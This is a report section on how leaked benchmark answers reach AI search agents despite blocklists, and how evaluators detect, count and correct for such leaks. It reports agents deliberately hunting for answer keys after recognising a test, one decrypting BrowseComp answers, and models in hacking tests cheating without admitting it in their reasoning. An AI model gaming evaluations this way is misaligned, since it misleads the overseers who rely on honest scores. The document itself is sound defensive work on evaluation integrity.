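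## How answers get past the filter

A filter can pass all of these checks and still let answers through, because an evaluator can only test it on known pages. Pang and colleagues provide the best collection of published cases. They examined transcripts from several open-source search agents and printed excerpts from nine runs. Some of the agents opened pages on Hugging Face, so they were evidently running without the Glasseek filter. The excerpts show where unfiltered agents find answers, and an evaluator can check whether a given blocklist would have blocked each page.

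### Copies of the dataset

Anyone who has downloaded a benchmark can upload it again under another name, on another site or as part of a larger collection. In one of the nine runs, the agent reasoned that a Hugging Face page showing a change to someone's copy of BrowseComp might contain the answer, and opened it. The page gave the answer under the labels "gold", "gold_answer" and "reference_answer". In another run, an agent asked the fetch tool to find the question and its reference answer in a data file from the same copy.

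Both addresses contained "browsecomp", so a blocklist with either that name or Hugging Face would have blocked them. It would miss a copy named after the uploader's own project and stored on an unlisted host. Han and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their leak detector, which looked only for addresses containing both "huggingface" and the test's name. When they blocked Hugging Face, most of the gain from searching remained. They attribute this to useful evidence on other sites, possibly including more leaked questions in papers, blogs and mirrors.

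The fetch tool also affects which copies an agent can use. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, an evaluator who switches to a better fetch tool may see leaks that didn't appear in earlier runs.

A dataset copy is recognizable in a transcript by its brackets, field names and, often, other test questions. Few ordinary web pages contain "gold_answer" or "reference_answer", so an evaluator can add such labels to the text rule. A rule that matches the question's wording also works, provided the fetch tool returns the question along with the answer.

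### Archives, caches and page readers

Web archives save copies of public pages, and search engines and the services that fetch pages for agents may also cache them temporarily to avoid loading them repeatedly. These copies can remain after a leaked page is removed. Han and colleagues asked for several unofficial copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted, but a successful request would leave any archived versions online.

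A blocklist of addresses misses a copy of a blocked page if the copy's address doesn't include the original one, unless the list also blocks the archive or page reader that serves it. If the fetch service uses a cache, the agent still requests the original address, so the blocklist works. But a reviewer who opens that address later may find nothing there and conclude that the agent saw nothing. Transcripts should therefore include the text that each tool returned as well as the address.

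None of the nine runs involves an archive or a cache, and neither Han and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a case. These routes are known mainly from how the web works. The best sign that they matter in practice is Anthropic's September blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, which includes Archive.today and a service that converts pages to plain text.

Such a leak would also have been hard to find with the published studies' methods. Pang and colleagues used a program to flag searches and page requests aimed at benchmark sites or names, then had a language model check what came back. The program could have missed an archived copy whose address didn't name the benchmark, though a text rule would probably have caught it.

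### Exam and homework sites

Benchmarks built from real exams can leak through study sites, which publish worked answers to questions that students post. For example, the question that Wang and colleagues traced to Chegg came from MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. A rule that matches the benchmark's name seldom catches these pages.

An address list would need to include the site that hosts the answer, and there are many such sites. Wang and colleagues' detection patterns include Course Hero, Quizlet, Scribd, and specialist sites for dentistry and Indian medical entrance exams. Anthropic's February list for Humanity's Last Exam has three study-help sites, and Chegg isn't one of them. An evaluator who borrowed that list for a medical test would have let the Chegg page through.

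Wang and colleagues also flagged any web address that contained "question", "quiz" or "test". This is a reasonable way to choose transcripts for closer reading, but it would work badly as a blocklist for a medical benchmark, because it could block an article about blood tests that the agent may need.

The wording rule suits exam sites because the questions are usually long and people tend to copy them whole. It should compare only the question, not the answer options, which some sites list in a different order. Wang and colleagues found that a reordered list could mislead the agent at first, but that the agent sometimes corrected itself a turn or two later. A reviewer who looks only at the turn right after the leak could wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect.

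### Papers that print test questions

Researchers often print a question and its answer in their papers to show how an agent succeeded or failed. In one of the nine runs, a search result included a passage from a conference paper labeled "Ground Truth Answer", and the agent then used the fetch tool to look for that answer in the PDF. In another, the agent opened an arXiv paper whose case study gave the reference answer and described how an earlier agent had reached it on a second attempt. Wang and colleagues list an arXiv paper that leaks questions from MedXpertQA, a medical test released in 2025.

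Researchers keep publishing papers about a test for as long as they use it, so a blocklist of those papers quickly goes out of date. The blocklist also has to cover copies on sites such as ResearchGate, OpenReview and Scribd, all of which are on Anthropic's February list. A paper that discusses a test normally names it, so a rule that blocks any page whose full text contains the test's name should stop most of these pages.

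In both transcripts, the agent's request to the fetch tool was the clearest sign of a leak. The agent asked for the "ground truth answer" in one, and for the benchmark question and any answer given with it in the other. Someone looking for ordinary evidence about a food shop would have no reason to ask for either.

Pang and colleagues document these leaks in an appendix that also prints several reference answers beside parts of the questions. Anyone who runs the same tests should add the appendix to the blocklist.

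### Code repositories and their issues

Users who find a mistake in a benchmark often report it on the project's public issue page, and a useful report has to identify the question and give the right answer. One agent's search results included an issue in OpenAI's evaluation repository about a possible error in BrowseComp. The agent guessed that the issue concerned its own question, opened it and read a corrected spelling of the answer, which it repeated in its reasoning. The grader marked its final response wrong despite the leak, and the excerpt doesn't show why.

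Blocking the official repository would have stopped this leak but not another, in which an agent suspected that its question came from a benchmark called DeepHalluBench and found the question and answer in a raw data file on GitHub. If two tests share questions, an evaluator has to block the material for both.

On coding tests, the answer may be a newer version of the software in which the bug is already fixed. SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs from open-source projects, and Hamin and Edelman found two tasks in which OpenAI's o3 model downloaded a newer version of the code and read the fix. The agents had internet access so that they could install the software they needed. The same package services supplied the fixed versions, so blocking their addresses would also have blocked legitimate installations.

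Sometimes a task contains information that helps the agent find the answer online. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The benchmark's makers had built the task from a public change to OpenLibrary's code, and the task's ID included GitHub's ID for that change. The agent submitted a patch that modified the same files as the public change. Neutral task IDs would make this kind of lookup harder.

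The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks used to test its two coding models were open to cheating to some degree. Agents could search the web for solutions or look at a project's later history, which had been left in the task files. The developers removed this history, reviewed every run with a language model and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

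Answers often get past the filter through the agent's commands, so a reviewer who checks only its searches will miss these leaks. A rule that matches names may catch an issue page, but a file that already contains the fix usually looks like any other code. Installing the required software in advance and running the task offline is safer.

### Logs of earlier runs

Researchers publish transcripts so that others can check their results. Each transcript normally contains the question and the agent's final answer, and sometimes a note on whether the answer was correct. One agent opened a collection of these transcripts on Hugging Face near the start of its run and read an earlier agent's answer to the same question. Another opened a search log on GitHub and then the raw version of the same file, so a blocklist would have needed to cover both GitHub and its separate host for raw files.

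A log can be more useful to an agent than the answer key because it also contains the searches and sources that led to the answer. An agent could copy the answer, open the sources listed in the log and cite them as its evidence. Its final response would look well researched, and a reviewer could detect the copying only by reading back to the page where the agent first saw the answer.

Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs can spread test material beyond its original source, but they also recommend that developers of open-source agents release complete transcripts, and they released their own. Both positions make sense, since nobody can check for leaks without the records. One compromise is to publish the queries and web addresses and give the full text only to reviewers who agree not to repost it.

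An address list tends to miss logs because research groups publish them under their own project names, often after the evaluator has written the list. A name rule may also miss logs that identify tasks only by number. A wording rule is more reliable, as long as the log includes the question.

### Reworded and translated copies

A journalist, teacher or blogger may explain a test question in their own words or translate it. The resulting page can be at any address, so a domain blocklist may miss it, and a rule based on wording usually will. If the page doesn't name the test either, catching it requires comparing its meaning with the question's, which a language model can do across languages.

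None of the three studies documents such a case, but their methods would seldom have found one. Wang and colleagues told their detection model to count a page as an answer leak only if it repeated long stretches of the question word for word, so the model would have missed a good paraphrase. Han and colleagues checked only web addresses. The Chinese and Japanese pages on Anthropic's February list may contain translated questions, but the system card doesn't describe the pages.

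The search service may affect how often agents find translations. When Wang and colleagues tested commercial agents on MedQA, Step Deep Research leaked far fewer answers than Google's agent. They suggest that Step Deep Research's search service favours Chinese sources and so returns fewer copies of English tests. If so, it might also return more Chinese translations.

If the transcript shows that the agent opened a page that fits every clue and then stopped searching, the answer may have gotten past the filter. A genuine source article may also fit many of the clues, so this pattern is only a reason to read the page.

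### Search snippets

Snippets can show answers from any of these places. In one of the nine runs, the agent searched for phrases from a question about an author's former job, and a search result showed part of a dataset record with the answer. The agent had already found that answer in independent sources, so Pang and colleagues don't conclude that the leak caused its correct reply.

A reviewer who checks only the pages the agent opened will miss an answer leaked in a search snippet. Text rules are also less reliable on snippets than on full pages, because snippets contain so little text to match. The excerpt from this run shows ten words of the question before the answer, just enough to trigger WebGPT's ten-word rule, so a snippet with one fewer of those words would have got through.

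### Accidental and deliberate retrieval

An agent can find a copy of its question without looking for one. A BrowseComp question combines clues that normally appear on different pages, but a copy of the question contains them all. If the agent puts several clues into one query, the search engine may rank the copy above the pages with the real evidence.

Other agents guess that they are being tested and look for the source of the question. Pang and colleagues number each thought, tool call and result in a transcript as a separate event. At event 68, the agent that found the DeepHalluBench file reasoned that its question probably came from that benchmark and that the answers might be available too. By event 89 it had identified the data file, which it requested in the next step.

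An agent that deliberately looks for the answers finds rarer copies mainly because it uses different search queries. A copy with few visitors may rank far below encyclopedias and news sites in a search about the topic, but come first in a search for the question's exact wording or the dataset's name. The agent may also go from a paper to a repository and then to a data file, or try another copy if one is blocked. It may even decrypt material that an agent that came across it by accident would ignore, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the answers to BrowseComp after recognising the benchmark.

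Several of the nine runs fall in between. For example, the agent that read the BrowseComp issue saw the issue's title in its search results and opened the page because it thought the issue might be about its own question.

Hamin and Edelman point out that the score is the same whether or not the agent meant to find the answer. Knowing whether it meant to does help evaluators choose controls. Accidental leaks usually come from copies that rank well for ordinary queries, so a blocklist built from earlier transcripts should cover many of them. A deliberate search can reach copies that no previous agent has opened, so evaluators have to rely more on text rules and transcript review in those cases.

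If an agent's stated reasoning mentions a deliberate search, that is useful evidence of one, but the lack of a mention proves little. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests seldom flagged cheating in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time. An agent's search queries and fetch tool requests are better evidence than its own account.

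A benchmark site in the search results is weak evidence that the agent was looking for test material, because the agent doesn't control which results the search engine returns. Wang and colleagues still treat it as a sign of intent. Their patterns also match everything on GitHub and any address containing the word "test".

Deliberate searches for answers may become more successful as models improve. On Cybench, Hamin and Edelman found that GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge in three cases and o3 did so in one, but they found no cases among the other models they checked. Four cases are too few to establish a trend. Across their benchmarks, Hamin and Edelman also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded, so better search skills could turn some of those attempts into leaks.

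### Do older tests leak more?

Leakage is likely to grow as a test gets older. More people upload copies, more papers print examples and more research groups publish logs. Most of these pages stay online, and search engines have more time to index them.

Wang and colleagues report more leakage on the older medical tests, but their figures only partly support an effect of age. By their counts, the agent found an answer leak for about 24% of questions from MedMCQA (released in 2022) and 8% of those from MMLU (2021), compared with between 1% and 3% for three tests from 2025. But MedQA (2020), the oldest of the six tests, had a rate of 2.7%, slightly below the 3.0% for Medbullets, one of the 2025 tests.

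How widely people share the questions may matter more than the benchmark's release date. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many preparation sites cover. The Medbullets questions also predate the benchmark's release, since they first appeared on Twitter in 2022 and 2023.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of newer pages more directly by limiting searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA but barely changed on GPQA. The drops are consistent with later pages leaking answers, but the limit may also have excluded good evidence, and it relied on incomplete records.

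The growth of Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam could reflect more thorough checking as well as new leaks. None of these sources compares the same agent on the same test at two different dates. The reason to think leaks increase as a test ages is therefore mainly that copies accumulate. An evaluator who reruns an old test should check it again for leaks, even if the last run was clean.

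### Do longer runs leak more?

Each search or page gives the agent another chance to come across test material. If each turn had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the answer, a 20-turn run would leak it about 2% of the time and a 200-turn run about 18%. Real risks vary widely between questions, and a question with no copy online won't leak however long the agent searches.

Current search tests allow very long runs. On BrowseComp, Pang and colleagues gave their own agent up to 500 turns per attempt and up to four restarts if it ran out of turns without answering, for a maximum of 2,500 turns per question. The hardest questions get the most turns, and they are also the ones where an agent would gain most from looking for a shortcut.

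Pang and colleagues give event numbers for eight leaks. Three happened within the first 20 events and five between events 90 and 200. Stopping the runs at event 50 would have prevented the later five. But the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the split is weak evidence of how often late leaks occur.

Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores are also weak evidence that larger runs have more leaks. Its improved check flagged 3 questions in the best single-agent version, compared with the 11 in the multi-agent version. The 3 include only questions the original check had missed, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

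In Wang and colleagues' results, run length can't explain why some tests leaked more than others. MedMCQA had the longest runs, averaging about 16 turns, and the most leaks. But runs on Humanity's Last Exam were nearly as long, at 14 turns, and leaked only 2% of the time, while MMLU runs averaged 6 turns and leaked 8% of the time.

Finding a leaked question may make an agent more likely to find its answer. On four of the five tests for which Wang and colleagues could estimate this effect, an agent that had already found the question without its answer was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later turn. The leaked question may have helped the agent search, but a question that appears on one site is also more likely to appear on others.

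To test how run length affects leaks, evaluators can give the same agent different limits on the same questions and count the leaks at each limit. This is fairer than comparing leaked runs with clean ones, because agents tend to answer soon after they find a leaked answer, which makes the leaked runs shorter. Leak counts at each limit would help readers interpret results like those in the Opus 4.6 system card, where the BrowseComp score rose as Anthropic raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup for missed leaks, so readers can't tell from the scores whether leaks became more common at higher limits.

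### Which controls catch which routes

In this table, the page-text rule covers both the test's name and the wording of its questions. The second column shows whether there is a documented case from Pang, Wang, Han, Hamin and their colleagues, or from the SWE-bench Pro example.

| Route | Published case | Address list | Page-text rule | Transcript review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset copies | Yes | Only on listed hosts or with the test's name in the address | Yes, if the tool returns the name or the question | Yes |
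| Web archives | No | Only if the archive is listed or its address includes the original | Yes | Yes, if the page text was saved |
| Caches and page readers | No | Yes for a cache behind the original address; page readers need their own entries | Yes | Yes, if the page text was saved |
| Exam and homework sites | Yes | Only listed sites | Yes by wording, seldom by name | Yes |
| Papers | Yes | Only listed papers | Yes, if applied to the full text | Yes |
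| Repository issues and data files | Yes | Only listed repositories | Usually | Yes |
| Repaired code | Yes | Difficult without blocking needed software | No | Yes, if it includes the agent's commands |
| Logs of earlier runs | Yes | Only listed hosts or projects | Yes, if the log includes the question | Yes, if reviewers trace where the answer first appeared |
| Reworded or translated copies | No | Only listed pages | Only if the page names the test | Yes, if reviewers compare meanings |
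| Search snippets | Yes | Yes for listed sites, if applied to results | Sometimes; the text may be too short | Yes, if it includes the search results |

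## Checking transcripts for leaks the filter missed

Transcript review can catch leaks from all of these routes, but a full test produces more text than people can read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that some agent evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Evaluators therefore use programs and language models to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to check.

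### Steps in the review

A thorough review combines four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. A program searches the agent's queries, search results, fetched addresses and commands for benchmark names, dataset hosts and phrases like "ground truth answer".
2. Another program measures how much of the question appears in the text that each tool returned.
3. A language model reads that text beside the question and the reference answer, and judges whether the text gave the answer away.
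4. A person reads the flagged passages and confirms or rejects each leak.

The evaluator has to decide how to combine the checks. Pang and colleagues count a leak only if a pattern matches and a language model also finds that the returned text closely matches the question. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but a leak that either check misses goes uncounted.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a study of agents that write programs for solving logic problems. The agents were supposed to work without the internet. A script searched their commands for signs of network use, such as download tools, and passed any matches as leads to a language model analysing the transcripts. A stronger model then examined the flagged runs. People reviewed every run labelled as cheating, along with several that no check had flagged.

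Having a language model read every transcript in full can be affordable. In a study of about 6,800 questions, Wang and colleagues spent $221 on language-model judging and $384 on running their main agent. But their agent averaged only 6 to 16 turns per question, depending on the test. When runs last hundreds of turns, an evaluator may have to send the judge only the passages that the first two checks flagged, plus a random sample of the rest.

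### Three types of leak and their detectors

Wang and colleagues sort leaks into three types, each with its own detector:

| Type | What the agent retrieves | How the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose address points to possible test material | Compares the addresses in the search results with patterns for dataset hosts, exam sites and benchmark names |
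| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or the passage behind it, without the answer | Divides the length of the longest common substring by the length of the question, and excludes answer leaks |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its reference answer | Asks the model DeepSeek V4 Pro whether the text contains both |

Metadata leakage is only a warning sign, because the patterns that flag it are broad and the agent may never open the page. On MedXpertQA, the patterns flagged 994 of 2,450 questions, but the agent retrieved a leaked answer on only 23 of those. Counting every flagged question as a leak would overstate the number of leaks by a factor of about forty.

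The patterns can also miss leaks. Wang and colleagues assume that the other two types happen only after a flagged address has appeared, so their counts may leave out answers on sites the patterns don't cover.

Wang and colleagues' detectors need a full transcript, which most commercial agents don't provide. For these agents, the researchers had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited URLs. They compared each question with the text of the visited pages and checked by hand whether the answer was there. This method misses answers shown only in search snippets.

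### Measuring overlap with the question

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters that two texts share. Dividing its length by the question's length gives a score of 1 for a page that reprints the question in full, however long the question is.

For example, the table compares the invented question "Which botanist named a moss after her violin teacher?" with sentences from four imaginary pages. The question has 53 characters, including spaces and the question mark.

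| Text on the page | Longest shared run | Ratio | Test material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which botanist named a moss after her violin teacher?" | 53 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "Which botanist named a small moss after her violin teacher?" | 31 | 0.58 | Yes |
| "She named it after her violin teacher." | 25 | 0.47 | No, a biography |
| "A plant scientist gave a moss the name of the person who taught her the violin." | 8 | 0.15 | Yes, a paraphrase |

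Adding the word "small" splits the shared run in two, and only the longer part counts. The paraphrase describes the same botanist as the original, but the longest run they share is "a moss", including the spaces on either side. The biography, which is legitimate evidence, scores three times as high as the paraphrase, so any cut-off low enough to catch the paraphrase would flag the biography too.

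Wang and colleagues give no cut-off, so an evaluator who copies their method has to choose one. Most real test questions are longer than this example, so an ordinary phrase is less likely to produce a high ratio. But leaks in snippets are also harder to detect, because ten words from a 60-word question give a ratio of only about 0.17, even if the answer comes right after them. A fixed rule like WebGPT's ten consecutive words works better on snippets.

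Differences in line breaks and capitalization also interrupt a shared run. The program should convert both texts to lower case and replace line breaks with spaces before comparing them.

### Asking a language model

Overlap can show that a page contains the question but not that it gives the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the reference answer and the retrieved text. For the text to count as a leak, the model had to find both a long word-for-word match with the question and the answer explicitly attached to it, for instance on the same flashcard or in the same forum post. A similar practice question about a patient of a different age didn't count, and neither did a clinical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

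These conditions prevent many false alarms. To catch paraphrases as well, the evaluator has to ask the judge whether the page contains the same question, in any wording, along with its answer. This broader check will probably raise more false alarms, because a source article contains many of the same facts.

The judge also needs instructions on what the test allows. Mohl and colleagues used language models to look for cases where an agent had access to the answer. The models wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking test, probably because its tasks involve looking for information that is meant to be inaccessible. On BrowseComp, a judge could make a similar mistake if it isn't told that agents may read the source article.

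*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives further advice on designing such a judge. The judge should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and cite the relevant part of the transcript, because models sometimes report text that isn't there. Long transcripts are best split into parts. If the evaluator switches to another judge model, they have to measure the judge's accuracy again.

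In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the researchers used a blocklist but expected it to have gaps, so they had a judge model inspect the files and transcripts from all 60 runs. The judge could return "contaminated", "clean" or "needs review", and it had to write up its evidence for each verdict. The "needs review" option let it flag cases it was unsure about, which a yes-or-no verdict would not allow. The judge also looked for a less obvious leak, in which the agent obtains another model already trained on the test's answers.

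### How accurate the judge is

A leak detector's precision is the share of the leaks it reports that are real, and its recall is the share of real leaks that it reports.

For Medbullets, Wang and colleagues labelled the first 160 questions by hand and found that their answer-leak detector had 100% precision and 83.3% recall. For MedQA, they checked only the leaks the detector reported, and found 94.85% precision. That check couldn't measure recall, because any leaks the detector missed were in transcripts nobody had read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across many benchmarks, also measured only precision, by checking a sample of flagged transcripts.

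At 83.3% recall, the detector misses one leak in six. If a study reports 50 leaks and all are real, the true number would be about 60 (50 / 0.833).

The correction is very uncertain, though. The detector found only ten turns with leaked answers in the whole Medbullets set, so its 83.3% recall can represent at most ten leaks found out of twelve. Even then, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%, so the 50 reported leaks could correspond to anywhere from 51 to 97 real ones. The correction also assumes that leaks on other tests are as easy to recognise as those on Medbullets. The detector would miss a larger share of leaks on a test whose questions circulate mainly as paraphrases or translations.

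Mohl and colleagues measured lower recall on a broader task. Their models had to notice any way an agent could get at the answer, including files left in its working folder, on benchmarks for coding, research, customer service and hacking. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the cases people had confirmed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42%. Between them, the two models found 75%, but they also flagged a fifth of the clean transcripts. By their figures, only about 40% of GPT-5.4's flags were correct, so an evaluator who accepted these flags unchecked would penalise many clean runs.

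To estimate recall on a new test, the evaluator also has to read some unflagged transcripts. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 40 contain leaks. The reviewers also read a random 95 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and find one leak. Each transcript in that sample represents ten, so the judge probably missed about ten leaks, which puts its estimated recall at 40 out of 50, or 80%. But one leak in 95 transcripts is consistent with anything from almost no missed leaks to more than 50.

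Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of a judge's recall requires about 100 confirmed cases, more than they had themselves. If one transcript in ten contains a leak, people would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. While developing their judges, the researchers added artificial flaws to tasks to get more examples. An evaluator could similarly paste leaked questions and answers, including some paraphrases, into saved transcripts and count how many the judge finds. Planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured recall is best treated as an upper limit.

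People also miss leaks, especially in long transcripts full of code. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the judge's verdicts from the people labelling transcripts, because the verdicts could influence their labels.

### Anthropic's reviews

For Claude Opus 4.6's run on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 flag transcripts for staff to check. Anthropic scored confirmed leaks as wrong answers. Later that month, an improved detector flagged three leaks that the first had missed. In a review like this, people can reject false alarms, but they don't see leaks the model missed unless they also sample unflagged transcripts.

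For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic kept the same procedure for Humanity's Last Exam, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reading the transcripts. Its tests of agent teams on BrowseComp used a more automatic scan. After the runs, a Claude model and an automated pipeline looked for leaked answers, and Anthropic counted every flagged question as wrong. The system card doesn't mention a human check at this stage. Without one, each false alarm on a question the agents answered correctly lowers their score.

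A Claude model that reviews another Claude model may be biased, since Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour the output of similar models. The risk seems smaller here than in grading essays, because the judge has to decide whether a passage contains a particular answer. A person can check that decision quickly if the judge cites the passage.

### Seeing an answer and using it

A confirmed leak means the answer reached the agent, but the agent may not have used it or needed it to succeed.

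In Pang and colleagues' run with the question about an author's former job, for example, the agent had already found the answer in independent sources when it began looking for the benchmark question at event 131. It gave the leaked answer at event 134, so the end of the run looks like copying. The leak may have made the agent more confident, but it didn't supply the answer.

The evidence that the agent used a leaked answer is much stronger in another case. After opening a BrowseComp record on Hugging Face, the agent wrote that the entry "directly gives the answer". Even so, the transcript can't show whether the agent would have found the answer some other way.

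Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the agent used leaked answers by comparing its tentative answers before and after each leak, across many questions. On MedQA, the agent had the right answer at 8% of the turns where a leak appeared and at 90% of the turns that followed. Some of this jump occurs because they counted a turn with no tentative answer as wrong. The agent also scored 89% on MedQA with web search turned off, so it could probably have answered most of the leaked questions from memory. On MedXpertQA, where it scored only 28% offline, the share of right answers rose from 8% to 48% after a leak. The leaks there probably supplied more answers that the agent didn't know, although the figures come from only 25 turns.

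On Mohl and colleagues' grading scale, a clear violation gets a 2 if it doesn't seem to affect the validity of the result, and a 3 if it affects whether agents pass or fail. To judge this for a search agent, a reviewer should note when the leaked answer first appeared, what the agent's working answer was before then, and whether its final answer matches the leaked one. If the notes are inconclusive, the evaluator can run the question again with the leak blocked.

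### What to do with a confirmed leak

When reviewers confirm that an agent found a leaked answer, the evaluator can mark the agent's answer wrong, drop the question, or extend the blocklist and run the question again. Each choice assumes something about what the agent would have done without the leak. Suppose an agent answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and reviewers confirm leaks on 20 of those 600. Marking those 20 answers wrong lowers the score from 60% to 58%, while dropping the questions lowers it to about 59.2%.

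| Treatment of the 20 questions | Assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | The agent would have answered all 20 without the leak | 60.0% |
| Mark them wrong | It would have answered none of them | 58.0% |
| Drop them | It would have done as well on them as on the other 980 | 59.2% |
| Run them again, with 14 correct | The new attempts show what it can do without the leak | 59.4% |

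Marking leaked answers wrong takes little work and prevents an agent from gaining by finding the answer key. But it is usually too harsh, because agents can often answer some of these questions without the leak. When Anthropic reran the affected BrowseComp questions, the Opus 4.6 agents still got 8 of 11 right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 5 of 11. For the best single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the leaked answers wrong instead, 3 for Opus and 9 for Sonnet. If those questions were like the ones it reran, about 2 of the 3 and 4 of the 9 would have been right without the leak.

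Dropping leaked questions also costs nothing, but it may make the score too high. Harder questions tend to need longer runs, which give an agent more chances to meet a leak, so the dropped questions may be harder than average. When an evaluator compares two agents, the same questions should be dropped for both so that their scores cover the same test. *Automated Hyperspecialization* excluded whole runs from its results after confirming that the agents had cheated. That makes sense when one violation could affect everything in the run, but a BrowseComp run normally covers a single question.

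Rerunning a leaked question with a new filter comes closest to measuring what the agent can do, provided the filter works. The agent may find another copy of the answer, so someone has to review the new transcript too. A single attempt can also succeed or fail by luck. If only a few questions leaked, the evaluator can get a steadier result by running each one several times and averaging the scores instead of keeping the best.

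An evaluator who drops or reruns leaked questions has to include those the agent got wrong, like the one where it read a corrected spelling in a BrowseComp issue and still failed. Rerunning only the correct answers can lower the score but never raise it. It is also best to choose the rule before anyone knows the score, because a rule chosen afterwards could favour the result the evaluator hoped for.

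## How much leaks and how much it changes the score

A leaked answer doesn't raise an agent's score if the agent would have got the question right anyway, so the number of leaks in a run doesn't show how many points they added. The published figures mix several kinds of leak counts and score effects.

### Four quantities

| Quantity | Meaning | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Share of tasks on which the agent meets test material with no filter in place | Han and colleagues, for Hugging Face only; Wang and colleagues, by type of leak |
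| Attempted access | Share of tasks on which the agent tries to reach test material, whether or not it gets any | Pang and colleagues, by one of their two definitions |
| Residual leakage rate | Share of tasks on which an answer still reaches the agent with the filter in place | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Score inflation | The part of the score, in percentage points, that is due to leaked answers | All four, by different methods |

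Attempted access can stay high even under a perfect filter, because an agent may keep requesting dataset pages that the harness refuses to return. An exposure rate shows how badly a test needs a filter, but not how well a given filter works. The relevant measure for a score from a filtered run is the residual leakage rate, which researchers seldom publish.

Each rate also depends on what the researchers count as test material, because suspicious addresses in search results far outnumber leaked answers.

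### From leaks to points

Score inflation is roughly the leak rate multiplied by the accuracy that the agent loses on the leaked questions when the leak is closed:

> inflation ≈ leak rate × (accuracy on leaked questions with the leak open − accuracy on the same questions with the leak closed)

Suppose an agent comes across leaked answers to 40 of 1,000 questions, a leak rate of 4%. It gets 36 of the 40 right (90%), but would have got 20 right (50%) without the leaks, a difference of 40 points. The leaks therefore inflate its overall score by 4% of 40 points, which is 1.6 points, or 16 extra correct answers.

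Inflation therefore can't exceed the leak rate, and it can be far smaller if the agent can answer most questions without leaks. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 questions of MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaks and legitimate evidence from the web together added only 2 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, where most agents in these studies failed most questions, a leaked answer is much more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

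The last term of the formula is the hardest to determine because nobody can observe how the agent would have done on the same attempt without the leak. Researchers have to estimate it, either by closing the leak and rerunning the question or by looking at how the agent did on other questions.

### The first measurement: Perplexity and Hugging Face

Han and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, in May and June 2025. They chose Perplexity because its API let them block sites, restrict a search to named sites and filter pages by date. The agents ran with default settings on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if their URL check found a Hugging Face copy of the test among the pages the agent retrieved.

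| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) |
| SimpleQA | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) |
| GPQA | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

The paper's headline figure of about 3% of questions is close to the result for Humanity's Last Exam but far from the result for SimpleQA. The GPQA figures count attempts rather than questions, and the researchers ran each of the 448 questions four times. Sonar Deep Research's 74 contaminated attempts could therefore come from as few as 19 questions or as many as 74, or 4% to 17% of the test.

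On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, which was about 7 points above their accuracy on the others. There was no such gain on GPQA.

Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions to test whether these gaps arose only because the contaminated questions were easier. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed a drop for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the comparison with other questions had hidden.

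If the 15% means percentage points, leaks inflated the score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 0.5 points (3.4% × 15), or around 13 of the 2,500 questions.

This estimate covers only one site. To look for other sources, the researchers ran each full test under five conditions: normal search, no search, Hugging Face blocked, only Hugging Face allowed, and only pages from before the test's release. With normal search, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam as with no search, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Scores were much lower when the model could search only Hugging Face than when it could search all pages from before the test's release.

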